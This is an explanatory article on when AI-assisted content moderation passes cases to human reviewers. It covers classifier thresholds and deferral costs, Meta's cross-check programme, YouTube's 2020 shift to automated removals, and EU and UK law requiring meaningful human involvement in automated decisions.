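# Human review queues for sensitive and high-stakes cases in AI-assisted moderation

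## How a moderation system passes a case to a person

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images, accounts and conversations an online service leaves alone, restricts or removes. Social media platforms moderate what their users publish, and AI companies moderate what people write to chatbots. Both use software for the first check because there is too much content for people to review it all. On the social network Bluesky alone, people wrote 1.41 billion posts in 2025, by Bluesky's own count. Cases that the software does not settle wait in a review queue for a human reviewer, who approves, changes or rejects the action the software proposed.

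Some waiting cases need more care than others because they are sensitive or high-stakes. A sensitive case is one in which the person concerned is vulnerable, for example because they are a child, bereaved, abused or at risk of suicide. If a widow appeals after software removes a photograph from her husband's memorial page, her case is sensitive, but a reviewer can undo most of the harm by restoring the photograph. A high-stakes case is one in which a wrong decision does serious harm, or harm that is hard to undo. *Platforms on the hook* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) describes one from May 2023. During a political crisis, a Pakistani politician called in parliament for the "sacrifice" and "hanging" of public officials, including himself, and a news outlet shared the video on Facebook. The politician was not vulnerable, but the decision was high-stakes. If the speech was incitement, leaving the video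 up could get people killed, and if it was rhetoric, removing it would hide a parliamentary debate from voters during the crisis.

The categories overlap because vulnerability often makes a mistake more harmful. A fourteen-year-old who writes that she has taken pills, for example, falls under both. But "sensitive" refers to the person and "high-stakes" to the consequence of an error, so a queue limited to vulnerable users would have missed the Pakistani video.

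### One post, from upload to training data

Suppose a Bluesky user uploads a photograph of a cut forearm. Bluesky sends the image to Hive AI, a commercial classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of about a hundred visual categories. Automod, Bluesky's rule program, then compares some of those scores with a threshold, the score that determines whether the software acts alone or defers to a person. If the self-harm score is 0.96 or higher, Automod attaches a "self-harm" label without human review, and other users get a warning before they see the picture. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs this process from code that Bluesky published in April 2024. The company may have changed its rules since, but in the paper's test the published version flagged 311 of 336 images that Bluesky had already labelled, so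 the reconstruction is probably close.

Under these rules, nothing happens at a score of 0.90, just as nothing would happen at 0.10. Other platforms treat the middle range differently. Meta says that on Facebook and Instagram, software decides the posts that clearly do or clearly don't break the rules, and people review the ones with unclear sentiment, complex language or imagery that depends on context. When software passes a case to a person instead of deciding it, this is called a deferral.

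The forearm photograph can still reach a person if another user reports it. A report opens an entry in the queue, and the entry keeps a history. AT Protocol's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* describes a review tool, Ozone, in which each report has a timeline showing every change of state, the moderator who made it, the time, any notes, and whether the step was automatic or manual. One possible change is escalation, which passes the case to a more senior or specialised reviewer, or to an outside authority. A report does not guarantee human review, though. Meta also uses software to handle user reports, and where the software can analyse the content, it acts or takes no action without human involvement.

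A reviewer then decides the case, but hard cases need more than one reviewer. Meta's automated systems flagged the Pakistani video 45 times, and two reviewers reached opposite conclusions. Policy and subject experts then found no violation, and Meta referred the case to its Oversight Board, a semi-external body that reviews selected decisions. The Board agreed with the experts. Users can also appeal decisions they think are wrong. On Bluesky, a person looks at every appeal, according to the company's *2025 Transparency Report Overview* and the full report.

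In the last step, which users never see, Meta uses every reviewer decision to train its software, so each decision also affects how the software treats later posts. If a reviewer merely goes along with a mistaken recommendation from the software (automation bias), that mistake goes back into the training data as a human-verified example.

### Where the person stands

A platform that advertises "human review" may mean any of four arrangements.

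In approval before action, the software recommends an action, which takes effect only after a person agrees to it at the approval step. This step suits reports to law enforcement because a police visit can't be undone, and Meta (2026) lists such reports among the decisions in which people "will continue to play a key role". Waiting for approval causes a delay, during which a harmful post may stay visible.

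In review after action, the software removes or labels a post immediately, and a person checks the decision soon afterwards and undoes any mistake. Fewer people see harmful posts this way, but some posts that broke no rules stay down for hours or days before they are restored.

In an appeal, a person reviews a case only because somebody complained. Appeals can reverse wrongful removals, and sometimes much of the sorting happens through appeals. Singh and colleagues, citing Bluesky's 2024 report, write that the company's label for sexual drawings and animation came mostly from artists who contested an automatic label on their work. Appeals do very little to catch missed threats, because people don't appeal decisions they never knew about.

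In an audit, people re-judge a sample of cases, ideally including posts that the software passed and no user reported. This comes too late to help most of the people affected, but it is the only one of the four arrangements that measures what everyone missed.

The EU's expert group on AI, as Vargas Penagos explains, distinguishes three roles for human oversight. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision, a human "on the loop" helps design the system and monitors it while it runs, and a human "in command" decides whether, when and how to use it. An approval step puts a person in the loop, and audits mostly serve people on the loop.

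At any of these points, the reviewer may check the software's recommendation and agree or disagree, or may decide afresh from the post and the policy. The strictest form of fresh decision is blind review, in which the reviewer sees neither the machine's recommendation nor another reviewer's decision. Legal scholars whom Vargas Penagos cites place real systems on a range from reviewers with full autonomy to rubber-stampers with nominal control, and call the rubber-stamping end "quasi-automation". Approval is quicker, but a fresh decision adds information that approval may not. When two people who judged the Pakistani video disagreed, Meta learned that the case was hard. Two quick approvals of the same recommendation would have looked like consensus. Statistics on human review usually don't distinguish approvals from fresh decisions.

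### Two ways to be wrong

Moderation software makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless case that it flags, and a false negative is a violation that it doesn't flag. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations. Recall is the share of real violations that the software flags. The invented numbers below show the trade-off between precision and recall. Of 10,000 posts, 322 break the rules, and the software gives each post one of four scores.

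| Score | Posts | Real violations | Precision if the software flags this score and above | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 95 | 95% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 88% | 54% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 75% | 70% |
| 0.01 | 9,700 | 97 | 3% | 100% |

These scores are calibrated, which means that 80 of the 100 posts scored 0.80 are violations. Real classifiers' scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated. A 0.96 from Hive can be read as a 96% chance of self-harm only if someone has compared such scores with reviewed cases and found that they match.

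With the threshold at 0.80, the software flags 200 posts, 25 of them harmless, and misses 147 violations. Lowering it to 0.50 catches 50 more violations but also flags 50 more harmless posts. Deferral can ease this tradeoff. The software acts alone on posts that score at least 0.95 and sends the 200 posts between 0.50 and 0.95 to the queue. Reviewers who made no mistakes would find 130 violations there and clear 70 harmless posts. The other 97 violations are among the 9,700 posts below 0.50, which no one will read unless a user reports them or an audit samples them.

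Accuracy, the share of all posts that the software gets right, hides this problem. Software that flagged nothing would be 97% accurate on these 10,000 posts. The figures that platforms file under EU law seem to show something similar. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects these figures for the second half of 2025. For user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15%, while Facebook reported 100% and 52%. YouTube's recall figure may well be a reporting mistake, but an accuracy figure without a recall figure is still nearly useless for judging how many suicide threats the software misses.

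### How much happens without a person

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send the European Commission a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision that restricts a user's content or account. On 2 September 2026, the front page of the Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed that 43% of decisions were fully automated, out of 3.80 billion statements that 367 platforms had filed over 180 days. This is the best single figure available, but it is not a very good one because shop listings heavily influence it. Two of the three most common grounds for action concern unsafe or prohibited products and consumer information.

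Among the eight large social networks that Trujillo and colleagues examined, TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although Meta's own transparency reports describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual but reported making practically all of them on the day the user created the content, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partly automated in the database but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere. These discrepancies may be partly a matter of definition. If a person judges one image and software then removes ten thousand copies of it, it is not obvious how many human decisions to count.

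Singh and colleagues used Bluesky's public, timestamped stream of moderation labels instead of relying on self-reporting. They took 10.7 million labels on posts from 2025 and measured the delay between the creation of each post and its label. They assumed that labels which arrive within seconds come from software and labels which take hours or days involve people. The median delay was 5.5 seconds for "porn" and 10.2 seconds for "self-harm", but 8.4 days for "rude", 10.8 days for "threat" and 13 days for "intolerant".

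Bluesky's transparency report supports the main inference, since it lists "rude", "threat" and "intolerant" as labels that moderators apply by hand. In the report, moderators also applied 8% of "self-harm" labels manually, which fits the delay data, where the slowest 5% of those labels took more than ten days. But the delay is a rough proxy, because the clock starts when the user posts, not when a report arrives. The 10.8 days for a threat therefore include the time before somebody complained, so they don't measure turnaround time, which runs from a case entering the queue to its decision. A long delay also need not mean thousands of separate human judgements. Half of all takedown labels came between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after the post, and roughly 210,000 of those posts contained only about 31,000 distinct records, which looks more like bulk removal of repeated content than reviewers reading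 one post at a time.

In an outside audit in the same study, three of the co-authors judged 1,000 labelled posts and agreed that 83.7% were harmful. Precision was 100% for "porn" and 89% for "threat", but only 51% for "rude", where the annotators often saw a reply without the conversation around it. They also judged 1,000 random posts and found 27 harmful ones. Bluesky had labelled 6 of these, a recall of 22%, though with so few cases the true value could plausibly be from about 11% to 41%. All 6 had the kind of label that is applied automatically. Bluesky had labelled none of the 17 posts that called for a manual label, which is roughly what one would expect if moderators mostly see what users report.

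To find out why automated moderation misses harmful images, researchers examined 336 unlabelled images that closely resembled labelled ones. They found 36 harmful images that both Bluesky and the published rules had let through. In 22 of them, a relevant score from the Hive classifier was at least 0.55 but below the threshold. In the other 14, Hive gave high scores in categories for which Bluesky had no rule. So in most of these misses the classifier had detected something, but the system had no middle band of scores that would have sent the image to a person.

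Bluesky's setup, which applies fixed rules on top of a classifier, is the older design. A conventional classifier learns from labelled examples, so when the policy changes, people have to relabel data and engineers must retrain the model, which can take months. A language model can take the written policy as input each time it judges a post, so a platform can change the standard by editing the document. Willner (2026) makes this case in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* and reports building a working labeller for requests to undress real people in about an hour. He co-founded a company that develops such tools, and he concedes that he had not tried the labeller on a second dataset.

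Meta is making the largest known move in this direction. In January 2025 it announced less reliance on automated tools, starting in the United States. But in March 2026 it said that more advanced AI would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, and that it would rely less on outside vendors. The new tools run on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, language models had replaced about half of all human review requests, and Meta planned to reach about 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content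 review staff with AI*, turns this into a share of staff rather than of review requests. A company that automates 90% of requests can still need many reviewers for the rest if those include most of the hard cases.

Meta says that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Those are company averages over billions of mostly routine posts, and they could improve even if results for rare and serious cases got worse. Staff who spoke to the Guardian in November were much less positive. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports their account of "skeleton teams", software that misses nuance in languages other than English, and users who find it harder than before to get a mistake fixed. Meta disputes this and points out that users can appeal. Repro Uncensored, a monitoring group, recorded 210 account takedowns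 on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The group can count only the takedowns it learns about, and major political events fell in the same period, so the increase can't be attributed to the language models alone.

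## When a person should decide before the system acts

If scores are calibrated, three in ten cases that score 0.7 are harmless. Whether the software should act on such a case alone depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether a person would make fewer mistakes. The standard way to work this out comes from pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a machine that can leave an item unclassified, an ability researchers call the reject option. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates the rule, which is to leave an item unclassified when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds the loss from leaving it unclassified.

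*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection, meaning the machine declines to decide, has a loss of 0.2. The machine then answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. If a rejection has a loss above 0.5, the machine should never reject, because even a coin toss has an average loss of only 0.5.

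In Chow's rule, a rejection has a single fixed cost. On a platform that cost has at least three parts, because the reviewer can also be wrong, the reviewer's time costs money, and harm can happen while the case waits. So a person should decide first when

software's expected loss > reviewer's expected loss + cost of review + cost of delay.

If *p* is the probability of a violation, the software's expected loss is (1 − *p*) times the loss from a false positive if it removes the post, and *p* times the loss from a false negative if it leaves the post up. The software should choose the action with the smaller expected loss. The table applies this rule to cases that all score 0.7, using invented losses. Both kinds of error have the same loss, and a reviewer gets 10% of cases wrong and adds a loss of 0.5 per case.

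| Case | Software acts alone | Person decides first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude post, an error costs 1 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 = 0.6 | Automate |
| Account closure, an error costs 100 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.1 × 100 + 0.5 = 10.5 | Review first |
| The same closure, and delay costs 25 | 30 | 10.5 + 25 = 35.5 | Act first, review afterwards |

The delay in the last row might be harmful because the account is sending scam messages while it awaits review. The software should close the account immediately, and a person can check the closure later. The total is the same 10.5, plus 0.3 times the harm of locking an innocent user out until the check. It stays below 30 as long as the harm of a temporary lockout is less than 65, compared with 100 for a closure that nobody corrects. Acting before review therefore suits actions that a reviewer can mostly undo.

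The harm from delay is hard to estimate because each case that enters the queue also slows down the cases behind it. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, account for this when deciding which posts need human review. Their algorithm estimates the loss from relying on the software's best guess for as long as people still view the post, and sends the post to a person only if that loss outweighs the number of similar posts already waiting. The same borderline post might go to a reviewer on a quiet night but be decided automatically during an election. In their simulations, this did substantially better than rules that ignore congestion, but the model assumes that reviewers always judge posts correctly, which makes review look better than it is. Reviewers' time is scarce. The paper cites 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023,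 or four million posts per reviewer per month.

### Which cases are worth a person's time

The more serious an error would be, the stronger the case for human review, provided the reviewer is more accurate than the software. In the example, the reviewer's error rate is 20 percentage points lower. If review causes no delay, it counts as a loss of 0.5, so it is worthwhile when an error counts as a loss of more than 2.5. If the reviewer were wrong 30% of the time, as the software is, this reasoning would not justify review, however serious the case.

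People often judge better than software because they understand the context. Vargas Penagos notes that software performs worse on material that differs from its training data, a problem engineers call distribution shift. The UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, whom he cites, wants people involved in moderation during armed conflicts and where disinformation could lead to violence. However, a reviewer who sees only what the classifier saw loses most of this advantage. The annotators who judged "rude" Bluesky replies had roughly this problem, because they didn't see the conversation.

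A user's vulnerability can make either kind of error more harmful, so it doesn't always favour review first. It makes a false positive worse for the widow with the memorial page, and a false negative worse for the fourteen-year-old who writes that she has taken pills. If missing her is 100 times as harmful as showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it, the software should show the number as soon as the probability of danger passes about 1%, without waiting for a reviewer. Sending the police to her home should still require a person's approval, so one case may call for an automatic response and an approval step at the same time, for different actions.

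The company has to judge how bad each mistake is, including whether a wrongful closure is a hundred times as bad as a wrongly removed insult, and whether harm to the company counts alongside harm to users. The probabilities are uncertain too. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when software estimates its confidence scores from data, as moderation classifiers do. The arithmetic can still show which facts would change a decision, but a platform shouldn't treat the resulting threshold as exact.

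### A human decision as a matter of respect

Some people would want a human decision even if the software were just as accurate. Suppose a platform is about to close a woman's account that holds ten years of messages from a friend who has died. Arguably the company owes her a decision by somebody who can understand what the account means to her and who has to answer for closing it. Vargas Penagos lists dignity and accountability among the reasons legal scholars give for involving people. He also cites Solove and Matsumi, who argue that the emotional and non-rational elements of human decisions can be valuable in some situations. UNESCO holds that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility.

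One reply is that respect also requires consistency. When two identical posts reach different reviewers and only one comes down, the platform has not treated the people who posted them as equals. The two reviewers who disagreed about the Pakistani video show how easily this happens. A classifier normally gives the same post the same score, but it can also be consistently wrong about a whole dialect.

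Privacy can also count against human review. Someone who has told a chatbot about being abused may feel exposed when a stranger, even a well-meaning one, reads the conversation. The work can also harm reviewers, who may have to look at violence and degradation all day. Griffin and Stallman, whom Vargas Penagos cites, question the dignity argument because moderators' working conditions are poor, so a company would be protecting its users' dignity by harming its reviewers.

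The argument from respect seems strongest when the user has something to explain and weakest when the post is another copy of a known image. If a platform removes a post and a person promptly hears the author's complaint, the author has still had a hearing. Respect therefore requires a person to decide before the system acts mainly when the action can't be undone. EU law requires part of what this argument calls for.

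### What happens while a case waits

While a post waits for a person to decide, the platform can leave it up, take it down, or limit it, for instance by covering it with a warning screen or showing it to fewer people. This default is itself an automated decision, and it may matter more than the reviewer's. If a post stays up and gets 90% of its views on the first day, a review that takes two days can affect at most the remaining 10%.

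What to do with a post while it waits for review also depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. If a post scores 0.7, taking it down during the wait is wrong with probability 0.3, and leaving it up is wrong with probability 0.7. Leaving it up makes sense only if an hour of wrongful removal is more than 2.3 times as bad as an hour in which a real violation stays visible. That could be true of a candidate's speech on the day before an election, but hardly of a naked photograph that somebody has published of a former partner. Limiting the post's reach is a compromise, since fewer people see a real violation and a harmless post keeps part of its audience.

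### Cross-check

Meta started its cross-check programme in 2013 to prevent its most damaging false positives. If software or a first reviewer finds that a listed user's post breaks the rules, Meta leaves the post up until further reviewers have checked it. Until September 2020, most employees could add names to the lists. In October 2021 the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*.

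The most thorough public account is the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, from December 2022. A post by a user on the cross-check list went first to a regional team and then to a specialised team, the first with the authority to approve removal. Lawyers, communications staff and senior executives sometimes reviewed it after that. If any reviewer found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up.

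This design strongly favours the person who posted. Suppose each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. With two reviews, a harmless post comes down only if both reviewers are wrong, which happens 1% of the time, but a real violation stays up if either is wrong, which happens 19% of the time. With four reviews, a real violation stays up 34% of the time.

The posts also stayed fully visible during review. Meta's target for the regional team was 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity, but the average time to a final decision was more than five days. It was about 12 days for users in the United States and about 17 for those in Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta said the longest waits were for less severe content. But the Board cited press reports that the footballer Neymar had posted a video containing intimate images of another person without consent,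 and that it stayed up for more than a day and drew 56 million views. Meta blamed that delay on a backlog.

Users who were not on a list got much less protection. In 2021 Meta added a second queue, open to posts from anybody. An algorithm ranked these posts by the sensitivity of the topic and the poster, the severity of the penalty, the expected reach and the probability of a false positive. These factors are fairly close to the terms of the cost rule. But the regional teams had to deal with listed users first. If nobody reached a post within two to four days, it dropped out of the queue and Meta applied the original penalty. Reviewers found that 70% to 80% of the posts they did reach in this queue were harmless. If the unreviewed posts were similar, Meta was applying the wrong default to most of them. A smaller share of them may have been mistakes, since the ranking put likely mistakes near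 the top, but the Board thought it highly likely that a significant number were false positives.

Listed users' posts were also the only ones guaranteed to reach reviewers who could apply exceptions, such as the one for newsworthy content. About 0.01% of all content Meta had marked for enforcement reached such reviewers through cross-check.

The Board's most serious criticism concerned whether Meta was trying to prevent harm to users or to itself. Meta's highest sensitivity tag corresponded to the risk that a mistake would be escalated to its chief executive or chief operating officer. Meta also said that it preferred missed violations to wrongful removals in cross-check because of "the perception of censorship". It said the programme existed partly to protect journalists and community leaders, but it had no comprehensive system for deciding which of them to list. Meta often considered embarrassment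 to itself where the cost rule considers harm to users. It also gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

Meta agreed to carry out many of the Board's recommendations at least in part and declined five. The five included public labels for listed politicians and businesses, and figures on how many views violating posts get during review. Meta also said that it already removed some extremely severe content while review was pending, which is hard to reconcile with the Board's description that everything stayed up.

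By mid-2023 Meta reported that it had cleared the backlog for listed users and cut resolution time by 96% for 90% of cases, compared with the second half of 2022, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. A 96% cut would turn five days into about five hours. But the figure leaves out the slowest or otherwise unusual tenth of cases, which could still include a 222-day wait. Meta also made a 55% cut to a separate list of accounts that were fully exempt from certain penalties.

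Meta refused to base the treatment of posts awaiting review on how often reviewers had overturned similar decisions. It argued that this could create an assumption of guilt before the review, and that generalising by region would be unfair. These are good reasons to keep past overturn rates from the reviewer, but weaker reasons to ignore those rates when choosing the default treatment. Some default has to apply while a post waits, and past rates are probably the best evidence of which one does less harm.

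More recently, Meta has put more emphasis on Dynamic Multi Review, in which several people review the same post and the majority decides. If three reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. This is true for both harmless and harmful posts, so a majority vote doesn't favour the poster, unlike the procedure for listed users. The gain is smaller in practice because real reviewers share training and blind spots. Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) describes further investment in this system after the company consulted the Board about covering more users. Specialised reviewers still handle the most sensitive posts, including activism and journalism.

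### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

In spring 2020, by contrast, YouTube removed far more videos before anyone had looked at them, because the pandemic had sent many of its reviewers home. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company chose to let software remove more videos and accept more mistakes, rather than limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could check.

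| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | just over 41,000 | over 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The removal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, the appeal figures from MyJoyOnline, and the reinstatement figures from The Verge Today, which notes that some reinstated videos may have been appealed in an earlier quarter. The success rates come from YouTube itself.

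YouTube accepted the lowest accuracy in violent extremism and child safety, where it thought missed violations were worst, and removals in those areas more than tripled. It also reduced the harm from false positives. A removal can normally bring a "strike" against the uploader's account, but YouTube stopped issuing strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, except where it had very high confidence in the software. A creator who lost a harmless video therefore usually got no strike and could get the video back on appeal.

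The share of appeals that succeeded rose from one in four to one in two, which is evidence that accuracy fell. The number of appeals doubled in line with removals, as creators appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters. The success rate covers only the few creators who appealed. YouTube said that in each quarter its reviewers cleared millions of videos that software had flagged. If a large part of that checking stopped, the 160,000 reinstatements probably corrected only a minority of the mistakes.

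These figures describe the software of 2020. Meta moved in the opposite direction in January 2025, when it cut back automated scanning. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that scanning for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes". EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that mistaken takedowns and total removals both then fell. Actions against spam, for example, dropped from 436 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 366 million a year later. But a company that removes less will usually remove less by mistake, so the cutback could have reduced errors while letting more violations through. Meta had also begun to use language models to take posts out of review queues when it was confident that they broke no rules. This frees reviewers for other cases, but if the model is wrong, a violation stays up and no reviewer sees it.

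Meta is now replacing human reviews with language models, which is closer to what YouTube did. Comparing the two would require the share of appeals against Meta's decisions that succeeded before and after the change.

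## What the law requires a person to decide

European law lets software make most moderation decisions alone. It requires a person mainly when a decision seriously affects somebody or when a user complains. The law is less clear about how much that person has to do. Suppose a platform's software recommends closing accounts, and a reviewer must approve each closure. She approves 99% of the recommendations and spends ten seconds on each. Data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act have different tests for whether her approval is enough.

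### May software decide alone?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and that have a legal effect on the person or affect them about as significantly. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that contains safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

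Most moderation decisions probably don't affect people significantly enough for the law to require a person to make them. Hiding a rude reply is far less serious than refusing an online credit application, which is one of the GDPR's examples. But closing an account can be that serious if the owner earns a living from it. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly because its software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022.

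Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* quotes the company's reply that its policies include human reviews. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French authority that received the complaints. The Dutch ruling therefore supports treating some account closures as significant, but it doesn't settle how carefully a reviewer must look.

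The rules are stricter when a significant automated decision uses data about health, sexual orientation or political opinions. The company then needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Software that infers suicide risk from somebody's messages is arguably processing health data. Showing that person a helpline number is unlikely to count as a significant decision, but reporting them to the police might. Article 22 has no exception for saving a life when such data is used, so in the EU, human approval before a police report may be legally required as well as sensible. According to the GDPR's preamble, significant automated decisions also should not concern a child.

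### When a score is already the decision

A platform that employs the ten-second reviewer may still fall under Article 22. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in a case about credit scores.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that its customers made the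 actual decisions, but the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU's main worry was that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not refused the loan, and the lender could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody has objected. According to Rijo, the European Commission later tried to change that reading.

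Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as meaning that human involvement made no difference, because people at the banks followed the scores for almost all credit decisions. On that reading, even a careful reviewer might not help the platform if she nearly always agrees with the software, and a 99% approval rate looks like "almost all cases".

That reading may go too far. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court relied on the German court's account of what banks did. It did not examine how bank employees used the scores or whether they considered anything else. The case also involved two companies, and each could shift responsibility to the other. A platform that buys scores from an outside classifier is in a similar position, but one that runs its own classifier can't claim that somebody else holds the explanation. The judgment therefore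 makes a ten-second review a weak defence, but it doesn't establish that a 99% approval rate is unlawful.

A user who wants to challenge the closure has had a stronger claim to an explanation since February 2025, when the CJEU held in another credit case, C-203/22, that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. Rijo reports that a company can no longer refuse just by invoking a trade secret, but must submit that claim to the competent authority or court. For an account closure, the company would have to explain how the software reached its recommendation. A note that "a member of our team reviewed your account" doesn't explain this.

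### The United Kingdom's more permissive rule

The UK loosened its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. A platform may now close an account automatically, even if the effect is significant, provided it has a lawful basis, tells the user about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use health data or other special categories of data remain more tightly restricted.

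The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), interpreted the phrase in draft guidance in March. The ICO was due to become the Information Commission on 30 September 2026. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), lists five criteria that a reviewer should meet every time she makes a decision about a person. The reviewer in the example meets some of these criteria but not all of them.

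| What the reviewer should do or have | The ten-second reviewer |
|---|---|
| Review the decision when she can still affect the outcome | Yes, because the closure waits for her |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Yes, since her rejections stop closures |
| Have discretion and authority to change the decision | Yes on paper, but not if her employer punishes rejections |
| Understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Unknown; it depends on her training |
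| Take account of the relevant data and factors | Doubtful, unless the case is very simple |

The draft sets no minimum review time or maximum agreement rate. An earlier ICO post addressed this case more directly. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output.

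The second part of that test matters because a 99% approval rate can have an innocent explanation. If 1% of the recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer also approves 99%. If 5% are wrong, 50 of every 1,000 are mistaken, but a reviewer who approves 99% rejects only 10, so at least 40 wrongful closures go through. The platform can't distinguish these situations by looking at her approval rate. It needs a blind review of a sample and records that show more than a click and a time. In its draft, the ICO tells organisations to record how the person was involved, and the GDPR makes companies responsible for demonstrating that they comply.

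The person must also be involved before the decision takes effect. If a platform closes an account at once and a reviewer checks it an hour later, the closure is solely automated under the ICO's interpretation. Spot checks don't change this, because most decisions never get one. The cost argument was for closing a suspected scam account first and reviewing it afterwards. In the UK a platform may generally do this with safeguards, while in the EU it needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 if the closure is significant.

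The ICO uses "human intervention" to mean a review that the user requests after the decision, as distinct from human involvement in the original decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) requires whoever carries it out to consider any new evidence from the user as well as the original data. A company normally has up to a month to act on the request. If the ten-second reviewer also handles these requests, she is much less likely to pass, because a user who contests a closure has usually written something she needs to read.

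Under the draft, software that only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, is not making a decision of its own. Blocking an exact copy of a banned file may count as applying such a rule, but scoring somebody's messages for suicide risk clearly involves an evaluation. The draft also says that a decision that matters little to most people can be significant for a child or somebody else at risk. If an organisation cannot reliably identify those people, the ICO wants it to apply the safeguards to everybody.

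All of this could still change. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026, that the ICO planned final guidance for the summer, and that a statutory code is not expected to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, has its own codes on prioritising content for review.

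### Must a person handle the complaint?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) doesn't generally require a person to make the first decision. A platform may remove a post automatically as long as it discloses what it did.

Article 16 lets people report content they consider illegal. A report must contain a substantiated explanation, the content's web address, the reporter's identity and a statement of good faith, as Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. If the service uses automation to process or decide on the report, it must disclose this when it tells the reporter the outcome. Under Article 17, platforms must also send the affected user the statement of reasons that they file with the Commission. The statement must disclose any use of software to find the content or help decide the case.

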